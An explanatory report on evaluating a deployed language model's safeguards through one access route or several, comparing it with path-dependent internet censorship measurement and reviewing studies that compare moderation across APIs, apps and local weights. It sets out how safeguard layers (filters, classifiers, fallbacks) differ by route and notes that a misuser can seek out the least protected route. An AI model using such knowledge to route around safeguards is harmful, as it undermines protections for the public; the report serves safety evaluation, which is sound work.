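# Testing a deployed AI model's safeguards through one access route or several

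## Access routes, safeguard layers and the problem with one test point

A large language model consists of its weights, which are a very large set of numbers, and the software that runs them. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights private and sell access in several places at once: a consumer app, a programming interface (API) for software developers, the platforms of the big cloud companies, and the products that other firms build on top. Each way of reaching the model is an *access route*. Region and account type count as part of the route where they change what a user gets.

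Developers put safeguards on their models to prevent them from helping with tasks such as writing malware or growing a pathogen. Some safeguards are part of the model's weights, so they are present on every access route that uses those weights. Others are separate programs, which a company can install on one route and leave off another. Safety testers commonly use a single route and report the result as a fact about the model, but they would have to test the other routes to know whether it holds there.

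A *safeguard layer* is one place along a route where something can stop or change a request. *Enforcement* is what all the layers on a route together do with a request: refuse it, block it, send it to another model, answer it, or soften the answer. Users see only the enforcement and seldom learn which layer acted.

### The kinds of access route

The simplest route is the developer's API, where a program sends text to the company that trained the model and gets text back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and offers it through its API. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is also available in Codex, the company's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work, a version of the ChatGPT app for work tasks.

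In a consumer app like that, the operator supplements the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words), often web search, and sometimes moderation. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of GPT-5.3 Instant through both the app and the API, counts all of these additions as part of the access method. This is sensible because the app's users cannot separate them.

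A *cloud host*, such as Amazon Bedrock, serves a model on its own platform, either by agreement with the developer or from weights the developer has published. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026 on Anthropic's own API and on Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came to two of these hosts in September. Sweetman and Moneypenny (2026) announced it for Foundry in *GPT-6 Astra*, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) followed five days later.

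The company that sells access to a model does not always run the servers. When Fable 5 came out, AWS (2026) offered it through both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Bedrock keeps data inside AWS infrastructure and comes with AWS's own filter, Guardrails. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS handles billing and login. Microsoft sells the newer Claude Fable 5.2 in Foundry, but its price list marks the model "Hosted on Anthropic" (Microsoft, 2026). A tester who treats Foundry and Anthropic's API as independent routes to Fable 5.2 may therefore be testing the same servers twice.

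A *routing service* takes requests for many companies' models through one account and passes them on. OpenRouter is one, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) mentions a variant of Astra listed there. A *wrapper* is a product or service that passes its users' requests to someone else's model, usually adding its own instructions and filters. The code editor Zed is an example. A *reseller* sells access to a named model without documenting where the requests go. Some papers call this a shadow API.

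One access route can also run through another. In May 2025 the editor Zed added support for Claude 4 through Bedrock (Zed, 2025), so a request typed into the editor could pass through a wrapper (Zed) and a host (Bedrock) before reaching the model. Customers can also set ChatGPT Work to run GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, according to AWS, so "we tested it in ChatGPT" is no longer enough to identify the route.

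Account type can matter more than any of this. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Two customers can therefore send the same prompt to the same model and get opposite results because one of them has been vetted.

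### One request, from the screen to the weights and back

Suppose someone uses a coding assistant that runs on Claude Fable 5.2 through a cloud host. They paste in a crash report and ask how an attacker could exploit the bug.

The request first goes to the assistant maker's software. This software adds a system prompt, which may include an instruction to decline security questions, and may also run its own filter. If this layer stops the request, the user sees the maker's own message.

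The host may have a filter too, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on conversations about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, using it to screen the user's input, the model's response or both. Screening only the response gave the most users a safe, relevant answer, but screening both blocked more harmful text.

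A safeguard can also rewrite a flagged response instead of blocking it. In one of Hu and colleagues' configurations, a second model rewrites the response and the filter checks the new version. The user then gets a milder answer that looks ordinary. Some rewrites on sensitive subjects left out support information that could matter for the user's safety.

The next layer is the developer's own classifiers, which are programs that look for particular kinds of misuse. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads Claude Opus 5's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes) on every request and passes on anything it flags. Such a probe has to run where the model's weights run, so the maker of a wrapper cannot supply one.

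According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when these classifiers stop a response, the customer receives HTTP status 200, the code for success, with a stop_reason field set to "refusal" and often a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Anyone who counts only errors will miss these stops. They can come before any output or partway through, and Anthropic advises discarding a partial answer. Zed had to add code to handle the signal in the same release that added Claude 4 on Bedrock.

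If the classifiers let the request through, the model may still refuse, because its developer trained it to. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this kind of refusal, which is written in normal prose, from a classifier stop and from a 400 error code for input that fails validation or a copyright check. Trained refusal is the only layer that comes with the weights. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that fine-tuning (further training by someone else) removes safeguards inside the model, although controls outside it can persist. A host that serves an altered copy of published weights might therefore have a working filter around a model that no longer refuses anything.

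Another possible outcome is that a different model answers. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics, and that these safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. For Fable 5.2, Microsoft names Opus 4.8 as the substitute on cybersecurity and Opus 5 on biology. Users see a notice when this happens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, and on the API a field in the response names the model that answered. A test script that saves only the text will miss the switch.

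Even the streaming setting changes the response. If the API is streaming the answer piece by piece, the substitute model continues from the partial answer. Otherwise, the API drops the partial answer and the substitute starts again.

The switch also depends on the route. API customers have to ask for it, and Anthropic offers the server-side version only on its own API and on the edition of Claude that it manages itself on Google Cloud. Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ignores the setting on Bedrock, Vertex and Azure, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. The question about the crash report could therefore return an answer from Opus 4.8 on one route and an empty refusal on another, even with the same weights and the same classifier decision. Microsoft promises its Foundry customers the substitute answer, which seems to conflict with the Inspect page. Sending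 one such request through Foundry would show whether customers get that answer.

Because several layers can produce the same outward sign, a tester should keep the whole raw response:

| What comes back | What may have produced it |
| --- | --- |
| A refusal in ordinary prose | The weights, the wrapper's instructions, or a fixed message from a host's or wrapper's filter |
| A success code with a refusal marker and empty or cut-off text | The developer's classifiers |
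| An error code | The developer's input or copyright checks, another company's filter, or an ordinary fault |
| A full answer under another model's name | The developer's fallback, or a retry by the wrapper's own code |
| A full but milder answer | A rewriting filter, the wrapper's instructions, or the weights |

Some safeguards leave no sign in the response, so an answered request isn't evidence that it went unnoticed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside model alignment and blocking safeguards. Anthropic requires data retention and safety review for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, as AWS (2026) explained for Fable 5.1.

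### What a test through one route can answer

A *single-vantage evaluation* tests a model through one access route (the vantage) and reports the result as true of the model. This practice is common. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) studied how models advise someone whose relative has just received a dementia diagnosis. They did so partly because caregivers already ask ChatGPT such questions. However, their findings are about GPT-4.1 and three other named models, while caregivers who open ChatGPT are using a product rather than a model alone.

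*Not the Same Protector* (2026) directly criticizes earlier audits of crisis responses for reporting answers collected through APIs as safety profiles of the models. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) call the general problem a "context-validity gap" in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. How serious the problem is depends on which of three questions a test is meant to answer.

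One question is what the weights can do. A single route may well be enough to answer it, provided few safeguard layers are in the way. Microsoft reports that Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Mythos 5.2, without Fable's cyber and biology safeguards, and expects Fable 5.2 to behave similarly. That is a reasonable inference about the model's own tendencies, since the weights are the same. Hu and colleagues likewise collected the responses for their main benchmark with no system prompt and with external filtering off. Using a heavily filtered route for this question would be a mistake, because if an input filter stops a prompt, the weights never process it and the tester learns nothing about them.

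A test can also measure what a typical user encounters. For this, the tester leaves the safeguard layers on, at their default settings, and tests the routes that most people use. The score should reflect what reached the user. One of Hu and colleagues' measures, harmful exposure, does this by dividing the number of harmful responses shown by the number of all incoming requests.

Someone who wants help with an attack can try several routes and keep using whichever one provides it, so the risk depends on what the least protected route allows, not on the average across routes.

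For a fixed set of test prompts, let h(r) be the share that get a harmful answer on route r, and let w(r) be the share of all use that goes through that route. The average exposure across all use is the sum of w(r) × h(r) over all routes, and the exposure on the least protected route is the largest h(r). An evaluation through one route estimates only that route's h(r).

If 4% of prompts get harmful answers on the tested route, the rate on the worst route is at least 4%. The test sets no upper limit on that rate, because even a route with no harmful answers is compatible with any result elsewhere. The average rate across all use lies between w(r) × h(r) and w(r) × h(r) + 1 − w(r), where w(r) is the tested route's share of use and h(r) is its rate of harmful answers. For example, if a route with 60% of all use gives no harmful answers, the average could still be as high as 40%. Such extremes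 are unlikely when routes share the same model weights, but this is an extra assumption that the tester should state.

A tester also cannot find the worst route by picking the one with the fewest filters. Filters can only remove answers, but a system prompt can make a model more or less willing to give them. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far chatbots endorse a pseudo-scientific claim, and found that scores were higher through the web interface than through the API for some models and lower for others.

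### The comparison with internet censorship

Researchers who measure internet censorship have faced a similar problem. They probe a country's filters from outside by sending traffic in and recording what gets through. They found that the results could depend on the *network path*, the sequence of routers that a packet crosses. A probe along one path ran into a filter, while a probe to the same destination along another path did not. Testing from a single starting point could therefore give a wrong picture of what the country blocks. Evaluating a model's safeguards through a single access route raises the same concern.

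The comparison fits badly in two ways. First, model outputs vary at random, so the same prompt on the same route can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time. Testers cannot always turn this randomness off. On Bedrock, for example, Claude Fable 5 accepts only 1.0 for temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Second, access routes often lead to the same weights, and sometimes through the same filters, so results from five hosts may amount to far fewer than five independent observations.

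## How censorship researchers find blocking that depends on the path

Governments that censor the internet usually rely on devices inside internet providers' networks. These devices read passing traffic and interfere with requests for forbidden sites. Researchers cannot inspect the devices, so they have to probe them. Some probe from inside the country, through volunteers or rented servers. Probing from abroad, called outside-in measurement, lets one laboratory cover many countries without recruiting anyone there.

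### Probing a filter from outside

Internet traffic travels in packets. Each packet has a header, which includes the addresses of the sending and receiving computers, and a body. For an outside-in test, the researcher picks a computer inside the country as the destination and sends it two requests. The control request names a harmless site, such as example.com, and the probe names a site that the country forbids. The destination computer is unrelated to either site. The researcher uses it only so that the packets cross the filter, which reacts to the name in the request.

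Each protocol puts the site's name in a different place. In DNS, the system that turns site names into numerical addresses, the name is in the query. An ordinary web request (HTTP) has it in a field called Host. An encrypted request (HTTPS) hides most of its content, but its opening message usually still shows the name.

If a filter reacts, the researcher sees one of these signs:

- An injected reply: the filter answers the DNS question with a false address.
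- A reset: the filter sends a forged packet that ends the connection.
- A dropped packet: the request vanishes and no reply comes.
- A block page: the filter returns a web page announcing that the site is forbidden.

Resets and missing replies also occur on networks without censorship, so they count as evidence of blocking only if the control went through normally. For DNS, Bhaskar and Pearce (2022), in *Many Roads Lead To Rome*, removed most of the doubt by choosing destinations in China with no open ports. Such destinations answer no requests, so any answer had to come from a filter on the way. This choice also meant that the test didn't cause any computer in China to look up a forbidden site, which could have caused trouble for its owner.

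Measuring from outside a country only detects filters that react to incoming traffic as well as outgoing traffic. In July 2024, China's national filter, the Great Firewall, blocked some site names, including google.com, only in requests leaving the country. Until recently, most researchers believed that it applied the same blocklist in both directions. In *A Wall Behind A Wall*, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025) tested 10,000 popular site names using rented servers in seven Chinese cities, the United States and Singapore. The receiving servers never sent resets, so any reset came from a device in between. The Great Firewall blocked about 479 names in requests leaving China and 411 in requests entering it.

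Wu and colleagues studied a second filter, in Henan province. It blocked about 122 of the names in traffic leaving Henan, even traffic to other Chinese provinces. Requests coming into Henan never triggered it, so probing from outside would not have found it. The researchers learned of it from users in Henan who reported online that they could not open certain sites. They found no regional filter in the other six cities, though they tested only from commercial data centres.

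### How a packet's header selects its path

Two distant computers usually have many possible paths between them. A router, which passes packets on towards their destination, may have several equally good outgoing links, and it spreads traffic across them. This is called *equal-cost multi-path routing*. Packets from the same connection should take the same link, because otherwise they might arrive out of order. The router therefore selects each packet's link using a number calculated from certain header fields, rather than at random.

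The fields often include the source and destination addresses and ports. Ports are numbers that computers use to tell connections apart. The destination port depends on the service, such as 80 for HTTP. The sender's computer normally picks an arbitrary source port for each new connection, and most people who run a test never look at it.

Suppose a router compares the last three bits of a packet's source and destination addresses, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match, and uses the last bit of the result to choose between two links. Bhaskar and Pearce point to router documentation that describes schemes of this kind. If the destination address ends in 2 (010 in binary), a source address ending in 7 (111) gives 101, and one ending in 8 (whose last three bits are 000) gives 010. The last bits of these results differ, so the two packets take different links. If only one link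 leads past a working filter, one sending computer will find the site blocked and the other will not, even if both are in the same rack.

Bhaskar and Pearce measured how much the header affects the path by tracing routes to one destination in each of 363 Chinese autonomous systems (groups of addresses under one operator, such as an internet provider). They traced each destination 196 times. On average, they found two different paths per destination when the header stayed the same, 110 when they used a new source port each time, and 134 when they used a new source address from the same small block. Anyone who repeats a test without changing the header therefore sees very few of the available paths.

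### DNS blocking in China

Bhaskar and Pearce built a tool called BreadCrumb to find out whether the path also changed the blocking. They sent DNS queries about three censored sites and one control to 10,000 Chinese addresses. The queries came from 200 source addresses and 100 source ports, giving 20,000 possible headers for each destination.

A missing reply could mean that the packet had met no filter or that it had been lost. The researchers therefore sent each unanswered question again with the same header, for 12 rounds. If any round produced an injected answer, they treated the earlier silence as packet loss.

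Even with this lenient rule, 37% of the destination addresses gave different results for different headers, and 56% of the networks contained at least one such address. In 95% of the changes, a header met either the expected censorship or none.

Retries did not help, because a packet with the same header generally takes the same path and misses the same filter again. The differences lasted through half a day of repeated tests, and a sample the researchers checked by hand days later gave the same results. A researcher who gets no injected answer will naturally suspect a lost packet and try again, and the retry will seem to confirm that the site is open.

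At an average destination, only 3 of the 200 source addresses escaped censorship, and at only 3% of destinations did the result change for more than a tenth of the headers. One probe to one address would therefore usually have given the right result. A large survey is more likely to hit an exception, because it tests more destinations and headers. The number of destinations where a source address met no censorship also varied almost twofold depending on the address's last three bits, so using a single address would have biased a laboratory's whole survey.

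When the researchers tried 75 sites on 492 destinations, some dating, gambling, LGBTQ+ and hacking-tool sites were open on certain paths where other forbidden sites stayed blocked. Censorship of all the sites that were open on these paths had begun within the previous two years, so perhaps some devices had not received the newer blocklist entries. The 492 destinations had already shown the most variation, so this run does not measure how common it is for a path to block only some forbidden sites.

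### The same test in 21 countries

The Great Firewall is unusual, and its DNS filter might have been a special case, so Bhaskar and Pearce (2024), in *Understanding Routing-Induced Censorship Changes Globally*, built a second tool, Monocle, which tests HTTP and HTTPS as well as DNS. They searched 249 countries and territories for blocking detectable from outside, and found it in 21.

For each country, the researchers chose a forbidden site and up to 60 destinations per network. They sent requests to each destination using every combination of 208 source addresses and 8 source ports, which gave 1,664 different headers, and used a harmless site as the control. They waited 30 minutes between repeated tests so that the destination computer would accept a reused header as a new connection.

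They then counted a header as censored only if every repeat showed blocking and no control did, and as uncensored only if every repeat went through. They discarded any header with mixed results. This rule keeps a single lost packet or a briefly overloaded filter from being mistaken for an effect of the path. It also excludes some real differences, so the totals are minimums. The rule assumes that a filter treats identical packets the same way, so it fails for language models, whose answers to the same prompt vary at random.

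The header changed the result in 17 of the 21 countries. It did so for 42% of the destination addresses and in 51% of the networks. The countries differed enormously:

| Country and protocol | Destinations tested | Share whose result changed with the header |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India, HTTPS | 3,316 | 100% |
| India, HTTP | 3,289 | 99% |
| Kuwait, HTTP | 1,188 | 91% |
| Indonesia, HTTPS | 979 | 84% |
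| Russia, HTTP | 1,808 | 66% |
| South Korea, HTTP | 951 | 17% |
| Russia, HTTPS | 2,526 | 15% |
| Iran, HTTPS | 1,347 | 9% |
| Iran, HTTP | 1,351 | 2% |

All the probes came from one university network in North America, so the shares describe what a researcher there would see. People inside these countries may see more variation or less.

A destination counts as changed even if only a few headers behave differently, so the share of headers that escape censorship also matters. At the median affected destination in Kuwait, 93% of headers escaped HTTPS censorship, so a single probe would almost always have missed the filter. For HTTP in China, the median was 1%. In Indonesia, roughly 48% of headers escaped at about 70% of the affected destinations. That looks like a router dividing its traffic between two links, only one of which leads past a working filter.

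Bhaskar and Pearce also examined how this could affect an ordinary survey. A global study from 2020 had used 11 or 13 destinations per country, so they drew samples of that size from their own data. Censorship changed with the header at 138 of the 362 destinations they drew. At the median destination among those 138, 47% of headers triggered no censorship.

At such a destination, a researcher who picks one header and sends it ten times has a 47% chance of getting the same wrong result ten times. Sending ten randomly picked headers once each takes the same number of packets, but the chance that all ten miss the filter is 0.47 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 1,900.

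### Why the path changed the result

Finding the cause required a map of each path. Every packet has a counter in its header, and each router lowers it by one. The router that brings it to zero discards the packet and normally sends back a notice with its own address. In a traceroute, a researcher sends copies of a packet with the counter set to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and can use the notices to list the routers in order. Ordinary traceroute programs send packets whose headers differ from the probe's and may map a path the probe never took, so Monocle sends copies of the probe itself.

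Bhaskar and Pearce then compared the paths where they saw blocking with those where they did not. One of the most common patterns pointed to filters that had failed or been misconfigured. In Indonesia, packets entered the provider Link Net's network through several neighbouring routers. Packets that crossed some of these routers triggered a reset, while those that crossed others went through. Nobody outside Link Net could check whether a device there was broken, so this explanation is an inference from the map.

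In India, blocking varied because packets to one fixed destination travelled through different cities after entering Bharti Airtel's network, and only some of those cities had a filter that reacted. Anyone who recorded such a result under the destination's location would have put the filter in the wrong place.

Other paths never crossed the censoring network. Packets bound for one destination in Rwanda left a router in Kenya by one of two paths. Censorship always occurred on the path through the provider MTN Rwandacell and never on the other path, which went through routers that did not identify themselves.

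Some cases remained unexplained. For HTTP in Iran, packets with different headers crossed the same visible routers up to a certain address, where some always got a block page and others never did. The filter may not answer traceroutes, or it may sit beside the path and read a copy of the traffic. In all of these countries, a site was open under one header and blocked under another, so the researchers needed the traces to tell the causes apart.

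### Changing the destination

A researcher inside a country can also vary the path by changing where the packets go. For *Pathfinder*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) sent requests from rented home connections in 120 countries to servers they ran. Each request named a forbidden site, but the server always returned the same page, so any other response revealed interference.

Using six servers around the world, they found inconsistent blocking in 110 of the 120 countries. About 8% of requests from India to the server in Bahrain were censored, compared with 37% to 60% of requests to the other five.

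They then put servers in four cities, using Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds in each. From South Korea, 99% of requests to Amazon's cloud were censored, compared with 77% for Microsoft's and 32% for Google's. Liang and colleagues attribute the differences to each cloud company's direct links with internet providers, which send packets through different networks.

The count of 110 countries comes from a less strict test than Monocle's 17 of 21. Liang and colleagues retried timed-out requests up to four times but did not require repeated tests to agree, so a filter that failed briefly could look like a difference between paths. Brief failures are much less likely to explain a gap as wide as South Korea's, which is based on more than 760,000 requests.

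### Blocking by a network in another country

The device that blocks a request may be outside the country under test. Packets often cross third countries, and a network there may filter everything that passes through. Researchers call this *transit censorship*.

In *Towards a Comprehensive Understanding of Russian Transit Censorship*, Ortwein, Bock and Levin (2023) looked for Russian blocking in traffic to 18 countries around Russia. They sent requests naming facebook.com to the entire address space of each country. They counted only block pages, because many Russian ones cite Russian law and link to the national blocklist, which makes their origin clear. They found blocking in traffic to nine of the countries and traced it to at least seven networks.

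The result depended heavily on where the researchers tested from. From a university in the United States, they saw Russian block pages on routes to all nine countries, including Lithuania and South Korea. From Sydney and Tokyo, they list only Georgia, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, so a study run only from Tokyo would have missed six of the nine. A later passage in the paper adds Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan for Sydney.

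The number of countries a provider affects is also a poor guide to how much it blocks. The provider Vimpelcom affected traffic to eight countries, but never more than 1,000 addresses in any of them. Miranda-Media affected only Ukraine, where it blocked requests to about 16,000 addresses. Ortwein and colleagues call their results preliminary and expect the true extent to be larger, because they did not count connection resets or dropped packets and had only three starting points.

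Lipphardt, Tashiro and Fontugne (2025), in *1-800-Censorship*, followed this up with data from OONI, a project whose volunteers test for censorship on their own connections. They took popular pages that the Russian networks blocked and checked whether the pages were also blocked on foreign networks with direct links to the Russian ones. They left out pages that other networks in the same foreign country also blocked. This left suspect networks in Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and elsewhere, including a Dutch network that returned block pages in an average of 57% of tests across 162 pages. They are only suspects because a direct link to a Russian network doesn't prove that the blocked requests went through it.

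### Locating the censor from overlapping paths

Researchers can sometimes work out which network is blocking a site without tracing the filter itself. Cho, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *A Churn for the Better*, did this by combining tests whose paths overlapped. If a site is blocked on one path, at least one network on that path is responsible, and any path on which the site opens rules out the networks along it. Enough overlapping paths may leave only one explanation.

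Here is an invented example, with four tests of the same site on the same day:

| Path | Networks crossed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C | Blocked |
| 2 | A, D, E | Open |
| 3 | D, C, E | Open |
| 4 | E, B, F | Blocked |

Path 1 leaves seven possibilities, since A, B and C could each be blocking the site alone or in any combination. Path 2 rules out A, D and E, so the blocking on path 1 comes from B, C or both. Path 3 rules out C, which leaves B. Path 4 adds a network, F, but the researcher can't tell whether F is also blocking the site, because B is enough to explain the blocking. To find out, the researcher would need a path that crosses F and avoids B.

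Cho and colleagues turned 4.9 million tests into logical statements of this kind and gave them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for combinations of true and false values that fit all the statements. They set up a separate problem for each site, type of interference and time period. About 92% of the problems had exactly one solution. They identified 65 censoring networks in 30 countries, and 24 of these also affected users in other countries.

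Internet routes change by themselves, so the researchers did not have to arrange the overlap. Within a single day, a quarter of the pairs of test point and site had more than one path. This variety was essential. When the researchers kept only the first path for each pair, nearly 80% of the problems had five or more solutions.

Just under 6% of the problems had no solution because the tests contradicted each other. If someone repeated the test of path 2 in the example a day later and found the site blocked, no set of censors could explain both results. Cho and colleagues attribute such contradictions to faulty measurements and changes in what a network blocks, so they solved short periods separately. Monocle's traces suggest that contradictions also arise because the method treats each network as either blocking a site or not, while some networks block it on only some of their internal paths.

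### Rules of method

A tester should vary the path deliberately. Bhaskar and Pearce recommend using many source addresses that differ in their last three bits, several random source ports, and carefully chosen destinations. BreadCrumb used 20,000 headers and found changes at 37% of Chinese destinations, while Monocle used 1,664 and found changes in DNS blocking at 25%. Bhaskar and Pearce suspect the smaller number of headers explains the drop. Testing only one protocol can also mislead, as the two rows for Russia in the table above show.

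When repeating a test, the tester should keep the header the same. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a different result came from a lost packet or a new path. Keeping the header fixed nearly fixes the path, though routes can still change over time. Bhaskar and Pearce found an average of no more than three paths over 144 repeats. Their main experiments took two weeks, and when they rechecked some cases two months later, much of the variation remained.

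Controls should cover each part of the test that could fail. A harmless site name shows that the path works. BreadCrumb also sent queries to public DNS servers outside China to confirm that the researchers' own equipment worked. Liang and colleagues sent test requests to their servers from 50 VPN servers in different countries to rule out filters near the receiving end as the cause of the blocking. In *Mind the IP Gap*, Martiny, Bin Tanveer and colleagues (2025) asked each DNS server about three of their own sites and discarded any server that got one wrong.

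Finally, the tester should record every setting that could affect the path, including those that seem irrelevant. Bhaskar and Pearce tried to explain odd results in a 2017 survey, in which about 10% of the results for Iran and 20% of those for China differed from the rest. In their own data, the header changed DNS results at about 7% of Iranian destinations and 25% of Chinese ones. These figures are close enough to suggest that the header explains the older results too, but Bhaskar and Pearce could not confirm this, partly because they lacked the source addresses and ports from the 2017 survey.

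The record should also include the version of the internet protocol. Martiny and colleagues compared DNS blocking over the older version, IPv4, and the newer IPv6, using pairs of addresses that belonged to the same DNS server. Most countries blocked less effectively over IPv6, and Thailand censored about 80% fewer IPv6 resources. *ProtoScan* (2025) found that Tanzania and Turkey censored only IPv4 traffic.

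The date of a test also affects the results. While Bhaskar and Pearce were collecting data, China introduced a new form of blocking that interfered with their HTTP and HTTPS tests, so they could report only the results from before the change.

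## What tests of one model through several routes have found

For language models, the equivalent of Monocle's experiment is to send the same prompts to the same model through different access routes and compare the responses. The few comparisons researchers have made cover web apps, local copies of published weights, a proxy and resellers, and each showed some difference. The size of the difference often depended on the *judge*, meaning the person, classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as a refusal or as harmful.

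### The API and the web app

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, compared the API and the web app for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and for OpenAI's ChatGPT running GPT-5. They wrote 100 statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and a mixed category that included violence, drugs and crime. Some expressed hatred or asked how to hurt someone. Others were ordinary questions about sensitive subjects, such as the events in Tiananmen Square. During one week in October 2025, the researchers sent all 100 to each model once through each route, always from California, and collected 400 responses.

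The judges then looked at each pair of responses and decided which was more "moderated", meaning more restricted, censored or cautious. Two of the paper's authors judged the pairs together, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them separately. For each model, the 100 pairs came out as follows:

| Model and judge | Web app more moderated | API more moderated | Both equally | Neither moderated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
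| Gemini, human annotators | 6 | 4 | 51 | 39 |
| Gemini, GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 66 | 7 |
| Gemini, Claude Haiku | 42 | 6 | 39 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, human annotators | 3 | 1 | 57 | 39 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o | 18 | 13 | 56 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Claude Haiku | 78 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web apps consistently moderate more than the APIs. All three judges lean that way, but the human annotators saw no difference in 90 of the Gemini pairs and 96 of the ChatGPT pairs. The remaining pairs split 6 to 4 and 3 to 1, which could easily be chance. Claude Haiku agreed with the human annotators on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

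The paper's abstract could also mislead a quick reader, because it presents GPT-4o's figures as the share of responses that each route moderated: 18% for both web apps, 9% for Gemini's API and 13% for ChatGPT's. Those figures count only the pairs in which one response was more moderated than the other. With ties included, GPT-4o classified 84% of Gemini's web responses and 75% of its API responses as moderated, compared with 74% and 69% for ChatGPT.

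A fourth judge's results for Gemini contradicted the others'. This judge was a classifier that the group had trained from DeBERTa, a small language model, to label single responses as moderated or unmoderated. It labeled 86% of ChatGPT's web responses as moderated, compared with 26% of its API responses. For Gemini, the figures were 78% for the web and 89% for the API, so the API looked stricter. Averaging the two models hides this reversal, because the averages are 82% for the web apps and 58% for the APIs.

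Part of the problem is that the language-model judges were instructed to count refusals, changes of subject, warnings and missing detail as moderation. ChatGPT's web responses averaged 2,752 characters, about twice as long as its API responses, while Gemini's web responses were shorter than its API responses. If a judge compared a long answer containing several warnings with a short answer containing none, it could rate either as more moderated, the long one for its warnings or the short one for its missing detail. An app's ordinary system prompt could cause such differences in length and warnings without any filter.

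Each response also had a label in the instructions, and the judges had to answer with one of the labels. If the labels named the interface, the judges knew which response came from the web app, and this may have influenced their answers.

The researchers also did not give the model quite the same input through both routes. Each time, they included a sentence telling the model that it was an expert at responding to statements. On the API, this sentence was the system prompt. In the web app, they could only put it at the start of the user's message, after whatever system prompt the app had. Models can treat these two positions differently, so the route was not the only thing that changed.

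The design also lacked two controls that a censorship researcher would expect. Nobody sent the statements twice through the same route, so the study can't show how much the responses differ when nothing has changed. It also had no harmless statements to serve as a control, as example.com does in censorship tests, a gap that Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge. Without harmless statements, a tester can't tell whether the web app is more cautious about sensitive subjects or just writes differently about everything.

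The study found large differences in length between answers from a model's web app and its API, which is good evidence that the two routes give different answers. The evidence that their safeguards differ is weak, and the study doesn't establish which route is stricter.

### The API and a local copy of the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's service. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, but DeepSeek V3 was the only one they tested both locally and through an API. They collected over 700,000 responses in total, using 1,118 sensitive statements in 13 languages. For the models they reached online, they also used VPNs to send requests from 12 countries.

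The study separated hard moderation, which is a complete refusal, from soft moderation, which includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers and false information. On average, DeepSeek's API softly moderated 26.8% of responses and the local copy 23.2%. Hard moderation was about the same, at 3.5% on the API and 4% locally.

The paper contradicts itself about which route moderated more. According to its abstract and conclusion, it was the local copy, but according to its results section, it was the API. The results section is probably right, because in a separate analysis of statements about religion in China, the API moderated about 41% of responses and the local copy about 24%.

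The researchers sent each query only once. They would have liked to send it five times and take the majority response, but could not afford to. Random variation should largely cancel out over thousands of responses, so it probably does not explain the gap in soft moderation. Different settings could explain it, since the researchers left all settings at their defaults, and DeepSeek's defaults may differ from those of the software that ran the local copy. The two routes may also have received different sets of statements, because each run combined up to ten fixed statements per category and country with up to ten drawn at random.

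Surprisingly, the API did not refuse more often, even though DeepSeek runs a filter on it that can reject requests. Perhaps the filter reacts to only a few subjects, so its effect disappears in an average over 13 languages and five categories. The gap on Chinese religion would fit this explanation.

The soft-moderation figures also depend on the DeBERTa classifier, which *Dual Standards* later used. It flagged about 54% of all responses as softly moderated, while the Gemini and GPT models that judged the same responses flagged about 16%. In one example, the model strongly disagreed with a statement that called gay people a burden on society. DeBERTa counted this reply as moderation, but the other judges did not. When two people checked over 12,000 classifications, they agreed with DeBERTa in 91% of cases. Someone testing whether a safeguard stopped a harmful answer would probably agree with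 the other judges, since nothing in that exchange shows a safeguard withholding information.

The classifier's training may be another weakness. Its examples of moderated text included 10,200 responses that ChatGPT gave to unsafe prompts, and its examples of unmoderated text included the same number of responses to harmless prompts. It could therefore have learned to recognise unsafe subjects instead of cautious answers. That can't fully explain its results, because it flagged only 13% of the responses from a model without guardrails.

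### The user's country

The same study found that moderation varied with the user's region. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated over 50% of responses to statements about German politics when the requests came from India, about 35% when they came from Germany and about 29% when they came from Brazil. The model was the same in all three cases, but each region may have been tested on a different random half of the statements.

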